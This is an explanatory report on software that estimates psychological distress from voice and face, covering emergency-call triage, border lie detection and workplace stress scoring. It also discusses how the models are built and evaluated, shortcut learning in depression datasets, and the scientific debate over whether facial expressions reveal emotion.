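# Distress Detection from Voice and Face in Forensic, Security and Workplace Decisions

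## What is distress detection, and who wants to use it on people?

Distress detection is the use of software to estimate, from a person's voice, face or both, whether they are in psychological distress. The software measures things like vocal pitch or facial muscle movement in a recording and turns the measurements into a score or label. Health researchers built most of this software because clinics were missing distress in their patients and staff had little time to ask about it. Researchers and companies have since proposed similar tools for emergency calls, police work, border checks and staff management. In those settings, someone other than a doctor acts on the score, and the decision is often not about the person's health.

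Emergency calls are the setting closest to the medical one. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) proposes a system of the same name for Caribbean emergency services, meant mainly for hurricanes and other disasters when every dispatcher is busy. A caller in the queue hears an automated message and describes the problem for 15 to 30 seconds. Over the next minute or so, the software transcribes the words, rates how urgent the reported events are, and gives the voice a distress score between 0 and 1. It then reorders the queue, so the distress score affects how long a caller waits. The dispatcher who picks up sees the distress indicators next to the transcript, can listen to the recording, and still decides how serious the case is. The system is only a design so far and has not been tested on real emergency calls.

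The design does account for callers whose voices are misleading. An off-duty firefighter may calmly report children trapped in a burning building, and a person who has lost their keys may sound just like a person whose house is on fire. Under the normal rules, the firefighter's call goes near the top of the queue and the call about the keys goes to the middle. But a distress score above 0.9 sends a call to the top after about 12 seconds, before the software has rated its content. A caller with lost keys who scores above 0.9 could therefore still get ahead of the firefighter, which the rest of the design is meant to prevent.

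iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, gave border guards a score intended to help them catch lies. Travellers answered questions from an on-screen avatar at home while a webcam filmed their faces, and the software looked for "subtle symptoms of stress", according to Defense One's *European Countries to Test AI Border Guards* (2018). At the border, a guard scanned the traveller's code and a tablet displayed a score out of 100, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). The system put suspected liars in a medium-risk or high-risk category. The Intercept's reporter answered all 16 questions honestly before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, but the software counted four of her answers as false and gave her 48. A Hungarian police officer said that the system suggested further checks on her, though nobody carried them out.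 Guards can refuse entry to travellers they consider dangerous. Travellers did not usually learn their scores, and the reporter got hers by filing a data access request under European privacy law.

Keeley Crockett, who worked on the system, told Defense One that it gives a risk score and does not make a fully automated decision. That is a fair description, but it leaves open how much weight a guard will give the score.

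In a call centre, software may act on the score without a person reading it. TechSpot reported that Cisco, which sells call-centre software, has a system that gives each agent a stress score. When the agent seems close to a breaking point, the software plays a "Thrive Reset", a montage of the agent's own family and holiday photos set to music, with inspirational quotes and breathing bubbles. Cisco says it keeps none of the data. Slides from Cisco (2025) show a similar process, in which data on the agent's interactions produces a burnout score that triggers automatic actions such as wellness breaks. The Memphis bank First Horizon was widely reported to be a customer, but it told Gizmodo that it had evaluated the technology and never committed to using it.

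### What counts as distress

TRIDENT scores people for distress, iBorderCtrl scored them for lying, and Cisco's system scores them for stress or burnout. *Automated Screening for Distress* (Rana, Latif and colleagues, 2019), a review written with cancer patients in mind, distinguishes several states that people tend to confuse.

Distress, in their account, is emotional suffering that compromises a person's ability to cope. It lies on a continuum from common feelings of vulnerability, sadness and fear to panic, isolation and existential crisis. It is subjective, and people show it in different ways. Estimates of how many cancer patients are distressed range from 25% to 60%, which suggests how much the figure depends on the threshold used and who is asked.

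Unlike a passing emotion, distress persists and may get worse if nobody does anything about it. Fear is useful to someone facing a gun, and it normally subsides when the gun is gone. By this standard, ten seconds of a frightened voice are evidence of fear but only weak evidence of distress.

Stress is the response of body and mind to a demand. It is an ordinary part of life and can do people good. Most people adapt to it, but it becomes distress when they fail to adapt, which depends on how long the stress lasts, how intense it is and how much control the person has. Scientists who study stress in the voice have had trouble agreeing on what stress is. *A forensic phonetic study of the vocal responses of individuals in distress* (Roberts, 2012) describes a 1990s workshop in Lisbon where participants discussed six definitions of stress and accepted all of them as correct, but could not agree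 on whether stress was a cause or an effect.

A clinical diagnosis of depression under the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, requires at least five symptoms from its list, nearly every day for two weeks. A person can feel angry, scared and abandoned by family and friends without meeting these criteria. Rana and colleagues concluded that people who are distressed but not depressed need a separate screening method.

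Forensic scientists use the word "distress" more narrowly. For Roberts, it is a psychological state in response to a perceived threat during a violent or life-threatening attack. It lasts minutes, while clinical distress may last months, and the two may not sound alike. One study reviewed by Rana and colleagues found that suicidal adolescents had breathier voices than others, and another found that depressed people looked down more and smiled less intensely. TRIDENT's score, by contrast, rises when a voice is high, loud and unsteady. A detector that works well on one kind of distress could easily miss the other.

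Most research on distress detection is clinical, and most of that concerns depression. Rana and colleagues summarised 75 studies of automated distress detection in health care, aged care and forensic work. Most of these detected depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as a stand-in for distress. A smaller group, on elderly people living at home, used speech recognition to pick out sentences such as cries for help, which relies more on words than on voice. Only two studies aimed to detect distress itself automatically, and even those sorted people into high, low and unclear distress based on their depression, anxiety and PTSD. All three conditions correlate strongly with distress, which is the case for using them this way. But Rana and colleagues also note that some distressed cancer patients do not count as depressed on existing scales, and a depression detector will tend to miss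 those patients.

The same review suggested that police could use the technology to rank calls by how distressed the caller sounds and respond to the most distressed first. It cites a doctoral thesis on victim satisfaction in volume-crime investigations for this, which is thin support for an automated system. It also proposed giving forensic phoneticians, the experts who analyse speech evidence, an objective measure of a victim's distress in a recorded attack, including evidence on whether the distress is authentic. Roberts reports that police officers and solicitors often ask these experts whether a recording of an attack is genuine, although the phoneticians' international association has a code of practice that bars them from giving opinions on a speaker's psychological state or sincerity. Hoaxes have now added to the demand for such a measure. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*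 (Diaz, 2026) reports that hoaxers are using synthetic voices and sound effects to make very believable fake emergency calls.

### How to tell whether a detector works

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with a reference measure called the ground truth, such as a questionnaire score, a clinician's diagnosis or an observer's rating. In a hypothetical test, 200 people record a voice sample and then fill in a questionnaire, which classes 40 of them as distressed.

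| | Distressed, by the questionnaire | Not distressed, by the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the person | 30 | 24 |
| Software does not flag the person | 10 | 136 |

Sensitivity is the share of distressed people whom the software flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people who are not distressed whom it does not flag, here 136 out of 160, or 85%. The 24 people in the top right cell are false positives. The Intercept's reporter was also a false positive, in a test for lying. The 10 people in the bottom left cell are false negatives, distressed people whom the software missed.

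Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure instead. In this example the software is right about 166 of 200 people, which makes it 83% accurate. A program that never flagged anybody would be 80% accurate, only three percentage points lower.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a flag. A lower cutoff catches more of the 40 but wrongly flags more of the 160. The right cutoff depends on what the flag is for. An emergency service may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one caller in danger, but an employer who questions staff about their mental state has less excuse for them. Galbraith and colleagues took TRIDENT's cutoff of 0.5 from earlier research and say they have not properly optimised it.

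These counts also cannot show construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Suppose the questionnaire in the example was the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that many of the studies in the 2019 review used. The left-hand column would then hold people who scored as depressed, rather than everyone in distress. A woman in acute distress who was not depressed would belong in the right-hand column, and if the software did not flag her, she would count as one of its 136 correct results. Better agreement with the questionnaire would raise the software's percentages but would not help it detect her.

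Other choices of ground truth also have gaps. In a poster, Salley proposed a "discreet" stress detector to help managers look after emergency dispatchers. The pilot data are 17,800 audio clips of actors performing emotions in English and Spanish. The clips carry eight labels, including angry, fearful, sad and calm, but none for stress. Roberts classed speech in recordings of real attacks as distressed because of the circumstances, while admitting that there was no way to establish what, or how much, each victim felt. That is probably the best anyone can do with such material. But a detector built on it would learn how people sound while being attacked, and one would have to show separately that this carries over to other kinds of distress.

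### Three claims that vendors run together

A company selling this technology may claim that a voice has changed, that a person is distressed, or that a person is lying or unfit for something. Each claim needs different evidence.

The first claim is the easiest to support. Software can measure whether somebody's pitch is higher today than it was in an earlier recording, but it cannot tell from this alone why the pitch went up. Researchers at the Lisbon workshop listed background noise, physical exercise, fatigue, alcohol, illness, injury and workload, as well as emotion, among the things that put speech under stress. Many systems also have no earlier recording to compare with. TRIDENT guesses the caller's sex from the first three seconds of speech and then measures pitch against a fixed baseline for that sex. The TRIDENT paper acknowledges that a relaxed woman with a naturally high voice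 may get a raised distress score even though her voice hasn't changed, and that a stressed man with a naturally low voice may not score high enough.

To support a claim that a person is distressed, a vendor needs a ground truth for distress and test results from people and recordings like those the system will be used on. A test on cancer patients in a quiet clinic is weak evidence of how well a system will work on callers with bad phone lines. Some vendors already make such claims about live emergency callers. According to Knogin's documentation for *PSAP Audio Intelligence*, last updated in July 2026, the product detects stress, age range and possible intoxication in a caller's voice and alerts dispatchers during the call.

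Testing a claim that someone is lying or unfit requires a different ground truth, such as a record of who lied or did the job badly. Evidence of distress is a poor substitute, because honest travellers can be frightened of border guards, and a dispatcher who is shaken after a terrible call may have handled it well. Some emergency services assess work without any reference to distress. The City of Long Beach's *LB9-1-1 Leverages AI for Quality Assurance* describes software that scores dispatchers on every call for professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement. Supervisors can at least check these scores against the call itself, but they have much less evidence for checking a score for hidden stress.

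People wanted to detect guilt from the voice long before the current software existed. *Vocal Indices of Stress* (2013), a review in the *Journal of Voice*, noted interest in identifying stress in the voices of potential terrorists before an attack, and in the voices of criminals to detect lies and guilt. It also noted few consistent findings on how stress affects the voice, a question scientists were still debating.

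Behavioral Signals, which markets voice analysis to defence and security agencies, says on its website that its technology can do all three in any language: detect "stress or duress", predict whether a person intends harm, and detect trustworthiness. It suggests using the technology to assess a job candidate or a possible threat before a polygraph test. It also says that vocal cues and AI can help predict a person's intentions "with over 85% accuracy". The site gives no sensitivity or specificity for this figure and does not explain how anyone determined what the speakers really intended.

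## How does software turn a voice and a face into a distress score?

SIGMA (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how depressed a person is from their words, voice and face. Depression is the usual stand-in for distress. On the field's standard set of interviews, SIGMA outperformed every published system its developers could compare it with.

Suppose the recording includes a minute in which a woman tells an on-screen interviewer how she has been sleeping.

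### From recording to measurements

The software first works out who is speaking when, a step called speaker diarization, and discards the interviewer's speech. SIGMA treats whoever talks most as the participant, and its developers have not checked how often this is correct. The software then processes the woman's speech one utterance at a time. A typical interview leaves about 80 utterances, so one minute might hold ten.

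A speech recogniser also transcribes her words, with some errors. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, measured a word error rate of 15.3% on interviews like this one. The rate may be higher for elderly speakers. In one older study that Rana and colleagues reviewed, it was 43.5% for them and 9% for young speakers.

The software next measures the voice's fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, by comparing a short piece of the sound wave with a time-shifted copy of itself. If the two match best when the copy is shifted by 5 milliseconds, the folds are vibrating once every 5 milliseconds, or 200 times a second. Quatieri, Williamson and colleagues take a new reading every millisecond in *Multi-modal Biomarkers to Discriminate Cognitive State*, which would give up to 60,000 readings for our minute. The software also measures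 intensity, the energy of the sound, which is heard as loudness and depends partly on how far the woman sits from the microphone.

Jitter measures how much the length of the vocal-fold cycle varies from one cycle to the next:

jitter = average difference between neighbouring cycles ÷ average cycle length

*Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Assessment using Audiovisual Cues* (Dhelim, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists a study in which jitter, the variation in length from one vocal cycle to the next, averaged 0.0165 in ten control speakers and 0.0217 in ten suicidal speakers. In a voice vibrating 200 times a second, those averages correspond to variations of about 0.08 and 0.11 milliseconds. The spread among the suicidal speakers was about as large as the gap between the two averages, so one person's jitter is a weak guide to which group they belong to. Shimmer is the equivalent measure for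 the strength of each cycle.

The software measures speaking rate and pause length by marking where each speech sound begins and ends. Spectral features describe how the sound's energy is spread across high and low frequencies, which changes with the shape of the mouth and throat. SIGMA uses a standard list of such measures called eGeMAPS and keeps one set of values per utterance, so it loses any change within the utterance.

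The video of our minute, at 30 frames a second, contains 1,800 images. SIGMA's face measures come from a program called OpenFace, which places landmarks on the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw in each image. It uses the landmarks and the surrounding pixels to estimate where the head and eyes point and which action units are active. An action unit is a coded movement of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as the one that pulls up the corners of the lips. Orton (2020), in *Vision based body gesture meta features for Affective Computing*, reviews what researchers calculate from these readings, including blink rate, the length and intensity of smiles, the average angle of the gaze and how fast the head moves. These figures measure movement, which may or may not reveal a feeling.

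Many newer systems replace the hand-picked measures with learned ones. Wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, learned from unlabelled recordings by picking out the sound that belonged in each hidden part. Given a new recording, it produces a long list of numbers for each short slice of sound. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages these lists over a clip and trains a simple classifier on the result. The numbers carry more information than pitch or jitter, but nobody can tell what each one stands for. They also carry a lot of information about who is speaking, which causes problems later. Vision models can learn from unlabelled images in a similar way, but many datasets of distressed people release only the OpenFace readings, not the images, to protect the participants.

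### From measurements to a score

The system now has to combine its three streams, for words, voice and face. The simplest way is to join all the measurements into one long list and train a single model on it. Another is to train a model for each stream and average their scores, but then a flat voice cannot change how the system interprets the words "I'm fine". SIGMA uses cross-attention, in which the processing of each stream depends on the content of the others, but when Tang and colleagues removed it, accuracy changed by less than it did between repeated training runs of the same model.

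SIGMA boils the combined streams down to a severity value, θ. It then estimates how the woman would answer each question of the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with eight questions. Each asks how often a symptom has bothered her over the past two weeks, and she can score from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). In the standard form of this method, the chance that she scores at least k on a question is

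P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the severity at which that chance reaches one half, and a sets how steeply it rises around that point. The model learns a and b from the training data. For scoring at least 1, b is −1.03 for tiredness and −0.04 for loss of interest. So a person with θ = 0 has about a 74% chance of reporting some tiredness, but only about a 51% chance of reporting any loss of interest.

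SIGMA adds up the expected answers to get a total between 0 and 24. The usual cutoff for a flag is 10. The total covers the whole interview, and our minute contributes ten of the 80 utterances. By comparison, TRIDENT, the proposed emergency-call system, would have to score a caller from 15 to 30 seconds of speech.

### Where the labels come from

A model learns to reproduce whatever labels its developers train it on. If those labels are totals from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, the model learns to predict how someone would answer questions about the past two weeks. Every minute of an interview gets the same label, including any in which the person laughs. The PHQ-8 also leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts that ends the longer PHQ-9. Rana and colleagues found that most of the datasets were built to diagnose depression, although there are questionnaires about distress itself.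 The Distress Thermometer, for instance, asks patients to rate their distress from 0 to 10.

Clinicians supplied the labels for ANDROIDS, a set of Italian recordings of 64 depressed people and 52 others. A model trained on it learns to predict a diagnosis, which is closer to what a clinic needs. But clinical labels also depend on the cutoff chosen. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) used consultations scored on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression severity, and tested cutoffs of 8, 17 and 24. A patient who scores 12 counts as depressed at a cutoff of 8 but not at 17 or 24.

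Listeners label a recording by naming the emotion they hear, so a model trained on their labels learns to predict what listeners would say about a voice. Listeners often disagree. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) report in *MEDUSA* that about 20,000 clips in one podcast collection had no label that the listeners agreed on. They trained their system on the full split of votes, for example two listeners for "happy" and one for "neutral". When they used only the winning label, its performance scores fell by about 8%.

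Using actors avoids disagreement about which emotion a recording shows, because the script sets the emotion in advance. But a model trained on these recordings learns how actors portray fear or sadness. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) note in *ABHINAYA* that most of the widely used emotion datasets consist of actors performing scripts, and that models trained on them do poorly on real-world speech.

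Laboratory tasks give the most certain labels. Quatieri and colleagues recorded 17 volunteers and got usable data from 11. Each volunteer heard a string of digits and then a sentence, repeated the sentence aloud, and finally recalled the digits. High-load trials used as many digits as the person could reliably remember, and low-load trials used two fewer. Because the researchers set the difficulty, they knew how hard each trial was. But a model trained on these recordings learns to detect mental effort, so an employee who sounds like these volunteers may be concentrating rather than distressed.

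### The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus

Much of the research relies on one collection of interviews, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review of depression detection from language in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from this corpus or one derived from it.

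The participants were US military veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area, some distressed and some not. Some spoke to a human interviewer and others to Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. In one set of interviews, a person in another room chose Ellie's lines from a list of 191, which included questions, sympathetic remarks and noises like "uh huh". Researchers call this arrangement Wizard of Oz, and the published DAIC-WOZ dataset contains 189 such interviews. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, including some in which Ellie ran without an operator. Participants filled in questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). E-DAIC has labels for both, but the studies below all use the depression label. In DAIC-WOZ, 56 of the 189 people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire.

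In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) found that text models distinguished depressed participants from the others better when trained on the interviewer Ellie's lines than on the participants' own answers. Ellie's fixed lines were meant to make the interviews consistent, so they should have revealed little about who was depressed. The researchers trained two kinds of model on each side of the conversation separately and tested them on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for depressed people and one for everybody else. F1 combines the share of a group that the model finds with the share of its picks that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The two kinds of model scored 0.88 and 0.84 with Ellie's lines, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 with the participants' answers.

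The follow-up questions explain this. Ellie might ask anybody whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. If they said yes, the operator would go on to lines like "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". A model does not need the answers once it has learned that these lines mostly turn up in interviews with depressed people. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined closely, the model had used only four of Ellie's questions. The questions about past mental health come late in the interview, and a model trained only on the second half of Ellie's lines scored 0.84, as high as one trained on all of them, while a model trained only on the first half scored 0.60. By deliberately combining both sides of the interview, the researchers reached 0.90, then the highest text-only score on the dataset.

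The follow-up questions contain real information because the operator chose them after hearing the answers, but this means a person had to detect the distress first. Relying on these questions does not help at a border post or on an emergency line, where nobody asks about therapy.

Watawana and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found the problem in other interviews too. On ANDROIDS, where interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, a model reading only the interviewer's side scored 0.98, against 0.79 for the same type of model reading the participants' side. On E-DAIC the effect was less consistent, and one of the two model types did slightly better with the participants' words on the development set, the interviews set aside for tuning.

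Models can also detect the length of an interview. To process recordings of different lengths together, programmers pad the shorter ones with zeros, and a carelessly built model can use this padding to detect how long each person talked. In E-DAIC, length alone slightly predicts depression. Tang and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. A simple formula using only the number of utterances scored 0.141. Their voice-only and face-only models scored about 0.2 when they could use the padding and almost exactly 0 when they couldn't.

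### Current results on interviews

After blocking these shortcuts, Tang and colleagues tested SIGMA on 56 E-DAIC interviews not used for training. They trained each version five times and averaged the results.

| What the model received | Agreement with the PHQ-8 (CCC) | Average error, in points out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.746 | 3.36 |
| Voice only | 0.002 | 5.38 |
| Face only | 0.016 | 5.39 |
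| Words, voice and face | 0.762 | 3.30 |

The voice and face contributed almost nothing. Swapping in another participant's voice changed none of the finished model's predictions, while swapping the face changed 5% of them and swapping the words changed more than 80%. This is partly because the combined model starts from the words-only model, whose settings were frozen during training.

Tang and colleagues think that richer measures, which keep the changes within each utterance, might extract more information from the voice and face. Some published results look better, including a 2025 system by Li and colleagues in their comparison that used only audio and video and reached 0.584. SIGMA's own voice and face models reached only about 0.2 when they could infer the interview's length from the padding, so length is unlikely to fully explain Li's score. Still, a system that depends on what people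 say about their symptoms is a poor guide to how well software can judge somebody from the sound of their voice.

Even text models seem to work best when people talk about being ill. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to pick out the passages of each E-DAIC interview with the most and the least talk of depressive symptoms. Their text model's scores rose sharply on the symptom-heavy passages, while their audio model's scores hardly changed. A traveller's answers to questions about luggage would give a text model very little evidence of distress.

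As a screening test, SIGMA wrongly flagged about one in ten of the people below the cutoff (a specificity of 0.90) and missed about four in ten of those above it (a sensitivity of 0.59). When the researchers averaged the predictions from the five training runs, the model missed 10 of the 21 people above the cutoff, three of whom had scores between 16 and 19. SIGMA tends to score people with few symptoms a couple of points too high and people with many symptoms a couple of points too low. The test group included only two people who scored 20 or more, too few to show how SIGMA handles the most severe cases.

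Small test groups also make rankings unreliable. Ishikawa and Duke built 96 versions of a depression detector and ranked them twice, once by repeated testing on the 219 people outside E-DAIC's official test group and once on the 56 people in it. The version that ranked first in the repeated tests ranked 20th on the official group, and the version that ranked first on the official group ranked 41st in the repeated tests. When they redrew the 56 test participants at random thousands of times, the official group's top version ranked first in only 32.3% of the draws. A gap of a few points between two published systems may therefore be due to chance.

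To get a more reliable figure, they trained a model on all participants except one, tested it on that participant, and repeated this for every participant. The model combined the transcript with a depression estimate from gpt-oss-120b, an open language model they had instructed to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis. Its macro-F1 was 0.723, the best they know of under this stricter test.

### Emotion in everyday speech

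People in health interviews talk about how they feel, but a contest at the 2025 Interspeech conference, the main annual meeting on speech technology, used ordinary speech. The organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. The recordings came from podcasts and, according to Interspeech, run to more than 324 hours. Teams had to sort 3,200 test clips into eight classes: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. Each class had the same number of test clips, so random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

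Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues placed first among 93 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.4316 and an accuracy of about 43%, which means their system put more than half the clips in the wrong class. The system, MEDUSA, combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. The organisers' baseline, a speech model without a transcript, had a macro-F1 of 0.3293. Dutta and colleagues finished fourth, then reached 0.4402 after they finished training one component past the deadline. Human listeners also disagree about many clips, so a score near 1 is not a realistic expectation.

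Fear and sadness matter most for distress. On Dutta and colleagues' own validation clips, the combined system had an F1 of 0.56 for sadness but only 0.26 for fear. Fear was the rarest emotion in the training data, where neutral clips were almost 26 times as common. The two models that used only sound scored 0.12 and 0.17 on fear, while a language model that read only the transcripts scored 0.29. Podcast guests are rarely in danger, so fear might be easier to recognise in a terrified emergency caller, but the contest included no such callers.

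Dutta and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without special training. SALMONN, an open language model that accepts audio, scored 18.63%, not far above guessing, when asked to name the emotion in the clips. Llama 3.3, a text-only model, scored 32.78% from the transcripts. Training on the podcast clips raised SALMONN's score to 37.68%, the best result for any single model they tried. Both are open models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so these scores probably underestimate what current models can do. Still, the gain from training suggests that an off-the-shelf chatbot may be unreliable at judging how a caller feels.

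Newer depression systems use language models in a more controlled way, dividing the work among several copies or several models. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) has them work from the transcripts and the participants' audio, and adds the output of a ready-made voice model from the company Kintsugi Health. *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) first marks moments in a recording that might matter, such as a long pause or a downward look, and stores each with its time and measurement. Multimodal models, which can process sound and images as well as text, then check whether the recording supports each observation. If the behaviour and the words point to different conclusions, the system rechecks the text before deciding. A clinician can use the stored times to replay the moment behind a claim, which SIGMA's single total doesn't allow, but this doesn't strengthen the link between a downward look and depression.

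### Scores on new people and new datasets

Accuracy drops most when researchers test a model on people who were not in its training data. Yeh and colleagues divided the DAIC-WOZ recordings into short clips and set aside some clips from 38 people as a test. They trained one copy of a model only on clips of other people. For a second copy, they replaced some of those training clips with an equal number of clips of the 38 people that were not in the test. The first copy was 58.74% accurate and the second was 97.65% accurate.

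Each participant had given one interview and had one label, so a model that recognised the voice could repeat the label. The second copy could identify the speaker about 91% of the time, from 38 possibilities. Training meant to make the models ignore identity raised accuracy on new people to 62.36%. The best of all the models reached 70.31% on new people, about what a program would get by calling everybody in DAIC-WOZ healthy, since 133 of the 189 participants were below the cutoff.

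Such mixing is easy to do by accident. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies. At least six of them had the same people in training and testing, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely for the reviewers to tell. Vendors could make the same mistake, and a buyer who sees only an accuracy figure couldn't detect it.

Even when no participant appears in more than one data split, a model can score lower on the final test than on the development set. Watawana and colleagues' best model using the participants' words had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the DAIC-WOZ development set and 0.59 on the held-out test set. The model that used only Ellie's lines fell from 0.88 to 0.62.

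Datasets differ in language, questions, microphones and often in how they define depression. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two published systems that score about 0.95 on their original datasets, one Chinese and one Italian, and found that both did substantially worse when applied unchanged to other datasets. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) found that models trained on English recordings transferred fairly well, with scores mostly above 70% to 80%. But of the three English datasets it names, two cover Alzheimer's disease and only DAIC-WOZ covers depression. Models trained on MODMA, a small Chinese depression dataset, transferred poorly to all the other datasets.

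Some results for depression are encouraging. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) applied models trained on the general population to people with multiple sclerosis, a neurological disease, and the models were only modestly worse at detecting depression from the voice.

Facial analysis has had less testing of this kind. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) compared E-DAIC with recordings from a German clinical trial. Estimates of depression severity almost completely failed to transfer between the two. Classifying people as depressed or not depressed transferred better, but the results were unstable, and models trained on E-DAIC often put every participant in the German trial into the same class.

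## How well do voices and faces show what a person feels?

Distress detectors do much worse on people and datasets they weren't trained on. Better software may fix part of this problem, but it can only find patterns that exist, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who feel the same thing look or sound alike. Most of that argument has been about the face.

### Two views of emotion

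According to the basic-emotion view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, a handful of emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, and each has its own bodily response and facial expression. Theorists in this tradition agree on at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust (van Heijst et al., 2023), and many add surprise. On this view, an expression can vary between occasions, but only around a typical version. In the typical sad face, the inner ends of the eyebrows rise and draw together and the corners of the mouth turn down. In the typical frightened face, the upper eyelids rise, together with raised eyebrows or lips stretched sideways.

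Basic-emotion theorists expect a sad or frightened person to tend to look sad or frightened. If a man whose wife has just died smiles at his colleagues, these theorists would say he is hiding a sad expression, perhaps out of politeness.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, developed the rival theory of constructed emotion. She argues that a word like "anger" covers many different episodes that share no fixed core. In her view, the brain puts each episode together to suit the situation, using concepts the person has learned from their culture, and the facial movements depend on the situation too. So the widower's smile may be an ordinary way of grieving at work rather than an attempt to hide his grief, and he may sob, stare at the floor or laugh at other times that day. Someone who isn't distressed may also have a furrowed brow.

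If the basic-emotion view is right, a detector has a signal to look for, and its main problem is people who hide it. But if Barrett is right, a face shows little about what a person feels unless we know where they are, who is watching and what has just happened.

The two sides disagree less than they used to. Keltner and Cordaro, in *Debate*, defend the basic-emotion view but accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They point to gaze, voice, posture and touch as other ways people signal those emotions. The two sides still dispute how much expressions vary and whether anything stable underlies the variation.

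### How often faces match feelings

Many people outside psychology believe that a smile shows happiness and a scowl shows anger, and companies sell software based on this belief. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for it. The review drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science, report warns* (2019).

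A border guard who sees a traveller scowl may want to know how likely it is that the traveller is angry. In most experiments, researchers instead try to make people angry, for example with a film clip, ask them what they feel, and measure how often they scowl. The guard can't work out the likelihood of anger from that figure without also knowing how often people scowl when they aren't angry.

Barrett and colleagues set four tests for whether an expression, such as a scowl, shows an emotion, such as anger. People must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability, which is the same as sensitivity but with a scowl in place of a software flag). They must rarely scowl when they aren't angry (specificity). Both results must hold in other studies, in daily life and in other cultures (generalisability). There must also be good reason to think that the people counted as angry really were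 angry (validity).

Angry people scowl only about 25% of the time, Barrett told the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Otherwise they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) reports a figure of about 35% for partial scowls, based on newer data. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Observers who are free to give any answer may attribute a scowl to sadness, hunger or a wish to be left alone.

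Specificity matters because a scowl is weak evidence of anger if calm people often scowl too. Suppose that 35 of 100 angry people scowl. If 5 of 100 calm people also scowl, then 35 of the 40 scowling people are angry, and a guard who infers anger from a scowl would usually be right. If 30 of the calm people scowl, only 35 of the 65 are angry, and the guard would be right only slightly more than half the time. Most published studies do not report how often people make a given face without feeling the emotion, so it is hard to say which case is closer to the truth.

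The evidence is better on reliability, meaning how often the predicted expression accompanies an emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled experiments on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. There were 69 experiments with almost 4,000 people, by Barrett's count. The complete predicted expression appeared with the emotion about 13% of the time, and counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. Results also differed a lot between groups of participants, which suggests that something other than the emotion was affecting people's faces.

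Witkower and colleagues interpreted the same numbers very differently in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They calculated that the link is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across social and personality psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out studies that compared the same person in different states, and had kept studies of "amusement" out of their main analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues believe the link would have looked stronger with these included.

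Barrett replied that weak to moderate effects leave a lot of room for error when judging a single person. Both points can be true. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which matters to a theory of emotion. But if both measures follow a bell curve, a person whose expression is stronger than average has only about a 60% chance of feeling the emotion more strongly than average.

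The link can be weak even outside the laboratory, where emotions are stronger. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies that looked at whether judo fighters who had just won a match smiled in a way that crinkles the corners of the eyes, which many psychologists have treated as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

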